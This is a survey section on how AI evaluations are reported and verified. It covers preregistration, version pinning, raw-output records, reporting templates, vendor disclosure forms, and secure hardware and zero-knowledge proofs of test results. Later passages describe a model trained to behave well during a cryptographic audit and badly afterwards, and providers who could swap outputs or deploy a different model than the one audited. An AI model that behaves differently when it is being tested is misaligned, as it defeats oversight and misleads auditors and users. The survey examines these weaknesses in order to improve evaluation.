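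The four coders agreed well on which statistic each paper reported, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834 (a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of coders). They agreed less on whether the statistic suited the study, with an alpha of 0.536. Caban judged that 80% of the papers had used an unsuitable or incomplete measure, or none, but the figure ranged from 60.7% to 84.4% across the four coders. The finding that 26 of the 55 papers reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance is firmer, because a coder can check that directly in the paper.

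The models also had to quote the sentence behind each decision. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper. Caban found these automatically, which an auditor can do only by collecting quotations as well as marks.

A single agreement figure can hide that two checkers agree on factual errors but not on errors that need judgement. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a language model re-checked 70 invalid outputs from prediction systems, and its agreement with the original classifications gave a kappa of 0.464. It matched them on 40 of 42 mechanical errors, such as a number outside the permitted range, but on only two of 28 errors that required it to interpret the output.

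Models may also score reports too highly. On a 28-item checklist for reports of clinical research, Claude Sonnet gave three reports an average of 96%, while a human evaluator gave them 82%, according to *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026). The model gave too much credit on items that required judgement or looking at a figure. The exact gap is unreliable because it comes from only three reports and one human evaluator, but an audit with this bias would make disclosure look better than it is.

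*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes a sensible way to check how papers have been coded. A language model coded the whole sample, and a second model from a different company coded it again. A person then coded 30 of the papers without seeing either model's answers or evidence. The person agreed with the first model 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. They differed on only one of the 30 papers on the question behind the main finding, which was whether researchers had repeated their evaluation. The person's coding also showed that the two models usually disagreed because the second model was wrong, not because the papers were unclear, which comparing the models alone could not have established.

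### Credit for paperwork

Even with perfect coding, a developer can earn credit for fully describing a bad test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* states that it covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on whether they have disclosed their risk thresholds, so a reckless threshold can earn the same credit as a cautious one.

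Auditors also depend on developers to tell the truth. Angulo and colleagues propose a form on which developers would record how they guarded against contamination. They acknowledge that the form would make missing statements easy to notice but could not prevent false ones. It accepts "unknown" as an answer, so developers have less reason to claim checks they couldn't do.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* found that results were more likely to hold up in papers that disclosed more, probably because researchers who report the number of test questions tend to have used more of them. Reporting the number did not itself make the results sounder. This link between disclosure and quality could weaken if developers start filling in the forms mainly to score well in audits, because they can report the size of a small test as easily as that of a large one.

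## Reporting standards and evaluation records

Suppose a developer announces that its model "refuses 98% of harmful requests". An outsider can't check this claim without knowing which version of the model the developer tested, which requests it used, and what it counted as a refusal. The developer may also have run five other tests without reporting the results. Researchers have proposed several controls to address these gaps, all of which involve settling parts of the evaluation record early and publishing as much of it as is safe.

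### Registering the plan

In preregistration, evaluators write down what they will test, how they will mark the answers and how they will analyse the results. They then deposit a dated copy where they can't change it. Regulators in most countries require this for clinical trials, because drug companies used to hide evidence that a drug didn't work or had side effects.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts preregistration to AI evaluation. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, which they register before testing. They can change the plan later, but must document and justify each change. Carro and colleagues point out that recent system cards from the largest developers give very little information about why the company chose its benchmarks or whether it ran others. They argue that a form completed after testing cannot solve this problem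 and may make a questionable procedure look respectable.

Selective reporting can change a result considerably. Suppose a model refuses 96% of harmful requests overall. On a test of 200 randomly chosen requests, it would refuse 98% or more about 10% of the time. If the developer runs ten such tests with fresh requests and publishes only the best result, the chance that the published figure is at least 98% rises to about 63%.

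Someone who compares a registered plan with the report can find dropped tests and thresholds that were changed after the results came in. The comparison won't show whether the developer first ran the test privately and then registered a plan it knew would succeed. Registering a plan also doesn't improve a badly chosen test.

Evaluators often can't settle every detail before trying the model. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a two-stage protocol. Before training a model, researchers record the problem, the variables, the data, the metrics and the baselines. After training and validation, but before opening the test data, they record the prediction method and the training details. In the refusal test, the developer could register the definition of a refusal at the start, adjust the prompt on practice requests, and register the final prompt before using the real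 requests.

For *Frontier Lag*, the academic-paper audit that set a minimum kappa in advance, the researchers registered their plan on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and listed their departures from it in the paper. In the plan, they also made commitments about how they would word the abstract for different possible results, which made it harder to present a weak finding favourably. The paper states that they registered the plan before the manuscript appeared online, but that alone doesn't prove that they registered it before seeing any results.

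Carro and colleagues cite evidence from other sciences that preregistration tends to reduce false positives. Nobody has measured whether it does so in AI evaluation. They demonstrate their protocol on six use cases, which is evidence that teams can follow it but not that it makes their results more accurate. Preregistration also seems to be rare in AI evaluation. The Evaluation Cards database, described below, has a field for a link to a registered plan, and Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found it empty for all 635 benchmarks. This may be partly because the database collects most of its information automatically from sources that may not record such links.

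### Pinning the versions

Pinning an evaluation means recording the exact version of everything that could affect the score, including the model, the prompts, the scorer and the harness that runs the test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the model LLaMA 65B, for which evaluators have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, because they used different harnesses.

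The name of a metric can be ambiguous too. Perplexity, for instance, depends on the unit of text the evaluator averages the loss over. The same total loss on the same text gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A reader who compared one paper's per-token figure for the original model with another paper's per-word figure for a compressed version could wrongly conclude that compression had damaged the model.

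For agents, evaluators also have to hold the scaffold fixed, meaning the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. Batzner and colleagues found that, on a hard set of tasks that involved reproducing scientific results, switching scaffolds substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

Published records often don't identify even the model precisely. In the Evaluation Cards database, one organisation reports a score of 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and another reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. Batzner and colleagues also found that 98% of the results they collected did not identify the service that ran the model, though a few large sources account for much of this. When they gave each of 31 reporting formats equal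 weight, on average 27% of results identified the service and 23% included the temperature setting.

Pinning exposes differences in procedure that would otherwise look like differences in ability, but it doesn't correct a faulty procedure. Anyone who reran RedSage-Bench with its original stop sequence would get the same score of zero for Qwen3.6 as the cybersecurity auditors did. Pinning is also less useful when a company withdraws the version it tested, because outsiders know exactly which version they need but can't get it.

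### Keeping the raw outputs

If the developer keeps every request, response and mark, an outsider can recompute the 98% figure and examine borderline refusals without running the model, even after it has been withdrawn.

Every Eval Ever is a shared file format and public database for evaluation records. Each record covers one evaluation run and has up to five blocks: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores, and, optionally, the individual prompts and outputs. The scores come with their scale and direction, so a reader can tell whether 0.31 is good or bad. Contributors can submit incomplete records, and the software shows missing settings as missing rather than filling in defaults. By 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands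 of dollars.

They also tested what raw outputs can reveal. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, the Stanford project, and compared the scores with the official ones answer by answer. This turned up several different problems:

- On a test of matching product listings, the two runs had no questions in common, even though they used the same recipe. A change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows, so the harness picked different examples.
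- On a reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero. In the new run, Pythia did answer, and earned low scores above zero.
- On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the model's answers.

Average scores alone would have shown that the runs differed, but not why. This is the most direct evidence for any of these controls, but it comes from the format's own creators, who could not always find the cause of a difference. When a record lacks details of how someone ran the model, readers may find a problem in the raw outputs without being able to explain it.

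The reliability of a raw file depends on the honesty of the person who submits it. The project's software checks that a record has the required fields in the right form, so an invented score in a correctly formatted file would pass. Showing that a file is genuine requires other methods, such as cryptographic proof. The outputs of one test also cannot show whether the developer ran another and left it out.

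Publishing every prompt would also create problems, because developers might train on the prompts and attackers might learn from them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer that has to fix the model. It concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of their test items to reduce contamination substantially. Withholding items prevents the public from fully checking the results, so for many safety tests the best available arrangement is to publish a sample and give the complete file to an outside body.

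### What the templates cover

Once the test is over, a template helps evaluators decide what to put in the report. The main ones differ in what they describe.

| Template | What it describes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | A developer's tests of chemical and biological capabilities | 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to the threat, test construction and marking, elicitation, model performance, baseline performance, and interpretation |
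| Audit Cards | The circumstances of an evaluation | Three principles (justifications, assumptions and limitations) and six features (who, what, how, access and resources, integrity, and review) |
| Evaluation Cards | Published results gathered from many sources | Information on the benchmark, the run and the model, with four warning signals |
| Every Eval Ever | One evaluation run | Source, model, settings, results and optional raw outputs |

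*STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Some of its criteria cover basic details, such as the number of questions, while others concern the judgement behind the result. Developers should state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would make them abandon their conclusion, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. They should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether staff disagreed in any important way, because a table of scores does not show whether a decision was rushed or disputed.

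The three model reports that Reed and colleagues examined illustrate how a shared template could help. All three companies used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human comparison, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company could have improved its report by adding what another had included. The reports came out before STREAM, so these findings provide a baseline, but no published follow-up has measured whether the standard changed what developers report.

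Audit Cards is a template for reporting AI evaluations. Staufer and colleagues based it on 25 papers and refined it through interviews with 10 experts. Evaluators who use it explain their choices and state their assumptions and what they could not test. They also describe their expertise, their access to the model, their time and budget, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They can include all this in an existing report instead of writing a separate document.

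These details would matter for the refusal claim because evaluators who had two days and only the public chat window could easily miss ways around the refusals that a better-equipped team would find. An Audit Card would show that limitation and any conflict of interest the evaluators declared, but not whether the conflict affected their judgement. Staufer and colleagues found that the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2, so the amount of context varied widely even within one company. They did not test whether using the template would reduce that variation.

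**Evaluation Cards.** Released in June 2026, this tool avoids giving evaluators another form to complete. It combines records from Every Eval Ever with automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks and public catalogues of models. Ghosh and colleagues drew up its schema from a review of 52 papers and interviews with practitioners (the paper gives their number as 10 in some places and 12 in others). The tool then calculates four signals:

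- **Reproducibility** flags missing settings that someone would need to rerun the test.
- **Completeness** is the share of 28 descriptive fields that have been filled.
- **Provenance** identifies whether the developer or an outside party reported the result, and lists known risks of the benchmark.
- **Comparability** flags results for the same model and test that differ by more than 5%, along with any differences in the settings.

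The tool shows researchers which fields are missing and gives policymakers a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It doesn't assign grades, partly because developers might present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation.

The signals themselves contain errors. The median completeness of the 635 benchmarks was 10.7%, but this largely reflects what the database has yet to collect rather than poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators. Among benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with an automatically generated description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. Only 211 of the 635 had such a description. The software also has to identify when two sources refer to the same benchmark. It was right 77.4% of the time in a sample of 200 benchmark names, and a wrong match can create a false conflict between scores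 or hide a real one.

### The 98% claim, rewritten

With these controls in place, the developer could replace its slogan with something like this:

> On 3 June 2026, version 5.1 of the model, running on the public service with its standard safety filter on, refused 392 of 400 harmful requests (98.0%, with a 95% interval from 96.1% to 99.0%). The requests covered eight kinds of harm, with 50 requests for each. Six of the eight failures concerned phishing. Testers sent each request once, in English, without disguising it. Partial help and empty answers counted as failures. Two people marked every answer separately (kappa 0.82) and settled three disagreements by discussion. The model also refused 18 of 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous (9%). The developer registered the plan on 20 May and ran no other refusal tests on this version. The settings, the marks and 40 of the harmful requests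 are public, and an outside evaluator holds the full set of requests and answers.

The new version makes the model look worse but is far more useful. It shows that the model refused only 44 of the 50 phishing requests (88%), which readers could not tell from the overall figure. The result for harmless requests matters because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful ones. The new version also says that nobody tried to disguise a request, so the figure does not measure how often the model refuses disguised ones.

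An outsider can recompute the percentage from the published marks, compare the report with the plan, and send the 40 public requests to the same version. The outside evaluator can check the rest. Neither can confirm that the developer ran no other tests, or tell from the record whether these 400 requests resemble the ones people with bad intentions would send.

### Logging changes and mistakes

Few evaluations go exactly to plan. A service may stop responding halfway through, or a marker may discover that the definition of a refusal doesn't cover a common kind of answer. A deviation log records what changed, when and why, and whether the evaluators had already seen the results. Li and colleagues proposed a fault record for benchmark audits, which serves the same purpose for software errors.

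The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra starting access.

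Because AISI disclosed the error, readers know that the result applies to an attacker who starts with more access than AISI intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the comparison with it is still useful, because it shows that the extra access was not enough on its own. Measuring how much the error helped the newer models would require runs without it.

Published results also need corrections. In Every Eval Ever, nobody can alter a record once the project has accepted it. Contributors instead add a correction or retraction, so the original stays visible. When two valid results conflict, as with the two LLaMA scores, the database keeps both. On the Evaluation Cards site, the EvalEval Coalition invites anyone to report a wrong or missing number, citing a source, and keeps a version history of its corrections.

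A log contains only the mistakes that evaluators notice and are willing to admit. A careful team may also look worse than a careless one that records nothing. No study has measured whether keeping such a log makes evaluations more accurate.

### What vendors wrote on a real form

The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments in the United States, asks companies that sell AI systems to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how companies use the form by analysing 39 completed FactSheets and interviewing nine people from vendors and ten from the public sector.

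Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results, although the form asks for them. Eighteen of these mentioned a metric without giving a number. Other vendors gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", but hardly described the test. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. Vendors were much better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 received the top mark for that.

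The main reason seems to be that vendors and agencies wanted different things from the form. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, where a potential customer may first come across a product. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its answers. When asked about performance, some vendors reported business benefits, such as cutting the time needed to write a report by 70% to 90%. Time saved may matter to a buyer, but it doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong. Vendors also worried about helping competitors and about legal risk.

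Many agency staff wanted evidence that a system was good enough to buy, but some lacked the expertise to interpret technical answers, and one had no interest in how the AI worked. The coalition's review mainly checks whether vendors have answered the questions, not whether the answers are accurate or technically sound.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that people review the system's output for bias, the agency can ask who they are and what they look for. One official said a vendor had answered openly because it trusted the agency and knew the form wasn't a "gotcha". The researchers recommend following the FactSheet with discussions, tests or an outside evaluation.

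The study is good evidence that a form can circulate widely without producing much evaluation evidence. It is weaker evidence of how other templates would fare. The researchers worked with the coalition's leaders and recruited from organisations that were involved with the coalition or evaluated AI systems, and they had no comparison group of agencies that bought AI without FactSheets. Some answers may also have been vague because the questions were open-ended. STREAM's narrower questions, such as how many items the test contained, give vendors less room for advertising, but vendors can leave those blank too.

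### Why disclosure rules can fail

A compulsory template would deal with the blank answers but might not solve the other problems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in laws that require developers to disclose information about their training data. Each gap has a counterpart in the reporting of test results.

The *specification gap* is the gap between a law's purpose and the information it requires. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to say whether their training data include personal information, which gives people a general warning but doesn't let them find out whether their own data are included. Similarly, the original 98% claim would satisfy a rule that required developers to publish a refusal rate. Lawmakers can close this gap by requiring more disclosure, or researchers can develop ways to verify claims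 while revealing less of the underlying material.

The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone can check. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can learn very little about a model's training data from the finished model, so they can seldom tell whether a description of the data is accurate. Test results are easier to check, because someone with the same model version and questions can run the test again. But it is still hard to establish that a disclosure is complete, because an outsider who can confirm the reported results has no way of knowing about tests the developer did not report. Compulsory registration would help only if it covered every test and someone could inspect the developer's internal records.

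Finally, the *impact gap* occurs when accurate disclosure does not change what people do. Shen and colleagues draw on research into nutrition labels and other compulsory disclosures, which readers often ignore or misunderstand. Supporters of evaluation templates can reply that the templates' main readers are specialists, who are more likely than shoppers to use the details. The FactSheet interviews give both sides some support, because the form led some officials to ask better questions but others could not interpret the answers.

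No study has tracked whether more detailed evaluation reports lead to a purchase, a delayed release or a stronger safeguard. Procurement would be a practical place to start. Researchers could give some procurement teams ordinary FactSheets and others full test records for the same products, then compare which systems each group rejected and how often the systems it bought failed in use.

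## Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs of evaluation results

Developers often keep a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) secret, and outside evaluators often keep their test requests secret. Secure hardware or cryptographic proofs let an outsider check that a stated score came from a stated model and test without seeing the weights or the requests. In the refusal test from the previous section, the developer holds model version 5.1, the evaluator holds the 400 harmful requests, and the public sees only the 98% score.

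### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the hash or to find two files with the same hash.

The evaluator can therefore commit to its 400 requests by publishing a hash of the file that contains them before the test. A regulator that later obtains the file can hash it again and confirm that nobody has swapped the requests. When the content is easy to guess, such as a single "yes" or "no", an outsider could hash each guess and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing prevents this.

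The evaluator can also prove that one request belongs to the set without revealing the others. It hashes each request, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the "Merkle root", remains. With 400 requests, it needs to reveal only that request and about nine hashes.

A hash identifies a file but gives no evidence of what anyone did with it. The developer could publish the hashes of a real model and a real test, then make up the 98%. An outsider also needs evidence that someone ran the test on the model.

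### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory. The processor stops other software on the machine, including software the operator controls, from reading or changing what runs inside the TEE.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains how remote attestation lets an outsider check which program a trusted execution environment (TEE) is running. The outsider sends the machine a fresh random number. The processor returns a report containing that number and a hash of the software it loaded, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider checks that the signature came from a genuine chip, that the hash matches an approved program, and that the random number is the one they sent, which prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

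### How an attestable audit works

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this hardware to test a model when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Start.** A TEE loads a public software package and creates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes an attestation that includes the public key, and both parties check this before sending anything.
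2. **Load.** The developer encrypts the model so that only the TEE can open it, and uploads it. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the audit code, which includes the scorer.
3. **Run.** The TEE runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area that prevents either party's files from interfering with the rest of the procedure. It outputs one combined result.
4. **Publish.** The hardware signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the software package, the model, the audit code and the questions. This statement goes into a public registry.
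5. **Use.** When a customer later uses the model, a new TEE retrieves the registry entry and stops if the model's hash does not match. The customer receives each answer with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

The customer checks the hardware signature and compares the hashes with the registry. Anyone can rebuild the public software package and confirm that it has the stated hash. A customer who gets a harmful answer can show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

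Releasing only one result protects the questions but removes useful detail. In the refusal test, readers would learn that six of the eight failures concerned phishing only if the parties had agreed to include this in the result.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run language models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, compressed to save memory, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarising, and responses to toxic requests (ToxicChat).

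| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The TEE cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU, so it excludes the extra cost of the TEE. A test that used 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using GPUs with secure hardware could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they have not built one.

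The accuracy figures also depend on how the scorer treats answers it can't read, and the hardware would have signed the figures whichever treatment was used. The compressed model's score rises from 51.4% to 57.4% if those answers are left out. The paper gives both 54.6% and 58.9% for the uncompressed model, and the higher figure may leave them out too. If so, compression lowered accuracy by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points, rather than the 7.5 implied by the table.

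The design lets a developer audit a compressed model and then deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model came from the full one. The attestation does not establish that the two models behave alike, so someone still has to test that.

### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The outsider relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer. In the notation of Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, the developer proves that it knows some w for which:

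C(x, w) = y

Here C is the calculation, x is the public input, y is the public output and w is the secret, usually the model's weights. The developer first rewrites the model as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, using a lookup table for steps that don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

The developer then encodes all the intermediate results in a polynomial, commits to it, and reveals its value at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points, so if there are 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false polynomial has less than a one in 10³¹ chance of matching the true one at a random point. The outsider can therefore check a very long calculation from a few values. To avoid a live exchange, the developer derives the "random" points from a hash of the proof so far, so it can't choose them freely.

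Scaramuzza and colleagues propose ZKMLOps, a framework that applies such proofs to audits. In their example, a bank has to show an auditor that its approved model produced a customer's credit score. The bank publishes a Merkle root of the approved inputs and a hash of the whole package behind the calculation, including the weights and lookup tables. The proof shows that this package produced the score from one of those inputs. The auditor can check the proof months later without seeing the model.

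| Model tested with ZKMLOps | Parameters | Time to create one proof |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on income data | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds |
| Small neural network for credit data | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds |
| Five versions of MobileNet, an image model | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7 to 7.9 seconds |

For the two smallest models, checking a proof took a third of a second or less. But creating one took roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model. The five MobileNet times are almost equal because the software padded all five calculations to the same size, so they are of little use for estimating how long larger models would take.

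Each of these proofs covers one answer. At the MobileNet rate, proving 400 answers one after another would take about 52 minutes. To certify a test score, the developer would also have to prove that it marked and averaged the answers correctly, a step that Scaramuzza and colleagues did not test.

An auditor can reduce the computing time by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. Proving one answer in a thousand cut the average time for the logistic regression to about 1.5 milliseconds per answer. Sampling can reveal widespread cheating but can easily miss a few false answers. If a developer altered eight of the 400 refusal answers and the auditor checked 20 at random, the chance of missing all eight would be about 66%.

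### Why language models were too expensive

Language models have billions of parameters and repeat the calculation for every token. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that ezkl, one of the two proof tools behind the ZKMLOps tests, could not handle widths above 512 on a machine with 64 GB of memory. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a width of 768. *NanoZK* splits the proof by layer, but it measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 and extrapolated from there to GPT-2.

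Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, identifies three obstacles to proofs for large models:

- **Exactness.** A proof needs a calculation with one correct result. Language models normally use rounded decimals, and the result can change with the order in which the chip adds them. One changed word can then alter the rest of the answer.
- **Wrap-around.** Fast proof systems use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, on which 3 and 15 look the same. A cheat could substitute one for the other unless the proof also limits how large each number can be.
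- **Size.** Proving one 16,384-token text from a model with 32 billion parameters involves about 600 billion stored values, too many for the memory of the machine.

An earlier system, zkLLM, took less than 15 minutes to generate a proof for each answer from models with up to 13 billion parameters. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

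### The proofs of November 2026

Two systems released in November changed this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a response. Solberg released Sable, which generates proofs for entire replies.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion used for each token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
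| Speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What it checks | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve still takes 70 to 95 times as long as ordinary use of the model. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running Sable's own version of the model. This overhead matters less for a test, which needs only a few hundred answers, than for a chatbot with millions of users. At Sable's rate, 400 replies of 4,096 tokens would take about ten hours on one GPU and cost about $26. FlashProve could process 400 texts of 1,024 tokens in about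 an hour.

Sable's price works out at about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $5.80 for the TEE prototype, even though its model is four times larger. The difference is mainly due to the prototype's slow processor, and a TEE on a GPU would probably be much cheaper than either.

The two systems suit different tests. One proved token is enough for a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a single letter, but it can't show that the model refused a request, because the harmful part may come later in the reply. FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule. Sable covers the whole reply, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

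Both systems prove results for a whole-number version of the model instead of the version that companies normally run. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. These comparisons don't show whether the whole-number version refuses the same requests as the original. If a developer tests the whole-number version but sells the original, the proved score belongs to a slightly different model from the one customers use.

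Song (2026) tries to avoid this in *FlashProve-Next* by checking random parts of the original calculation and allowing for small rounding differences. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which affects most of the calculation. A developer that wants a better safety score needs to change only a few answers, and Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee. Lowering the threshold for replaced tokens from 50% to 10% makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

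All these proofs cover only the language model, but an AI agent also depends on search results, files and tools. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a dishonest provider could invent a tool's output and so change what the agent does next.

### A genuine record of a wrong number

Suppose the audit code counts any answer that contains "I can't" as a refusal. The phrase appears in 392 of the 400 answers, so the code reports a 98% refusal rate. But in 40 of those answers, the model writes that it can't recommend the plan and then explains how to carry it out. The model refused only 352 requests, or 88%.

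The hardware signs the 98% result together with the correct hashes of the model, the requests and the code. The signature is genuine, and anyone who repeats the run with the same files and answers gets 98% again. A zero-knowledge proof of the same calculation would also be valid.

The record still has some value because it shows which code produced the number. If someone later finds a mistake in that code, they can identify every result that used it. But finding a mistake requires reading the code, which the auditor may have kept secret. Publishing the scorer while keeping the requests confidential would let outsiders look for such mistakes.

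The same limit applies to data from outside the TEE. As Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, secure hardware can show that a program took a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

### Passing the audit and failing afterwards

A correct scorer can still give a misleading result if the developer has prepared the model for the test. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) manipulated a model's training data so that the model behaved well during a cryptographic audit and badly afterwards. The audit certified an accuracy of over 99%, but the model scored less than 30% on fresh examples of the same kind.

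The attack left the cryptography intact. The proof correctly showed how the model performed on a fixed set of examples, but its readers wanted to know how the model would perform on others. Luck and colleagues propose stricter security definitions that cover fresh examples, and a general procedure that they prove meets those definitions. If the developer commits to the model before the auditor draws new questions at random, the developer can't tailor the model to those questions. Even then, the result applies only to the kind of question the auditor drew.

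### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

After an honest audit, a company could deploy a different model. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and compare it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only under test conditions. ZKMLOps proves facts only about the package the company committed to, which may differ from the service its customers use.

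The last step of an attestable audit closes this gap for customers whose requests go through a TEE. A provider could also attach a proof to each response, as FlashProve allows, or only to a random sample. A third option is to record answers and have a trusted party rerun the model to check some of them. According to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verifying AI development, proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

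The hash has to cover a model's standing instructions and filters as well as its weights, because a company can make the model more or less willing to refuse by changing the instructions or removing a filter. Every update then changes the hash, so the old result no longer applies. This is appropriate, since an update can change behaviour, but a company that updates its product every week would need an audit every week. It may instead commit only to the weights, which makes the link between the result and the product easier to maintain but less informative.

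### Trusting the hardware

The reliability of a TEE's signature depends on how well the manufacturer designed the hardware and protects the signing keys. Researchers have broken several kinds of TEE, for instance by exploiting information that leaks from the chip or by tampering with its memory. Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the chip's protections, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

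That exclusion matters more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing. A bank that rents a TEE mainly worries about the cloud company or other customers, but a developer being audited may own the building and the machines, and have months to tamper with them. Running the audit in a data centre that the developer doesn't control, or putting the machines in tamper-evident enclosures, would reduce this risk.

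Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers. A false score would then have to get past all of them, but each extra system is another place where the weights or questions could leak. The AViD summary reports that current secure hardware is generally unsuitable for running frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the chip, but users still have to trust software. Researchers have used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol, but according to Solberg, they tested the code that implements it without formally verifying it. Some proof systems also need a one-off setup that outsiders must be able to observe. Some, including both tools in the ZKMLOps tests, would be insecure against a large quantum computer.

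### Can verifiability undermine accountability?

Paris and colleagues argue that this whole line of research can lead people to trust the wrong things. To build a proof, researchers first have to turn a governance problem, such as whether a company developed a system responsibly, into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues contend that the usual ways of doing this depend on unexamined shared assumptions that contain systematic fallacies, creating loopholes that dishonest developers can exploit to gain trust they have not earned. Paris and colleagues propose a more interdisciplinary field that develops non-technical checks alongside technical ones.

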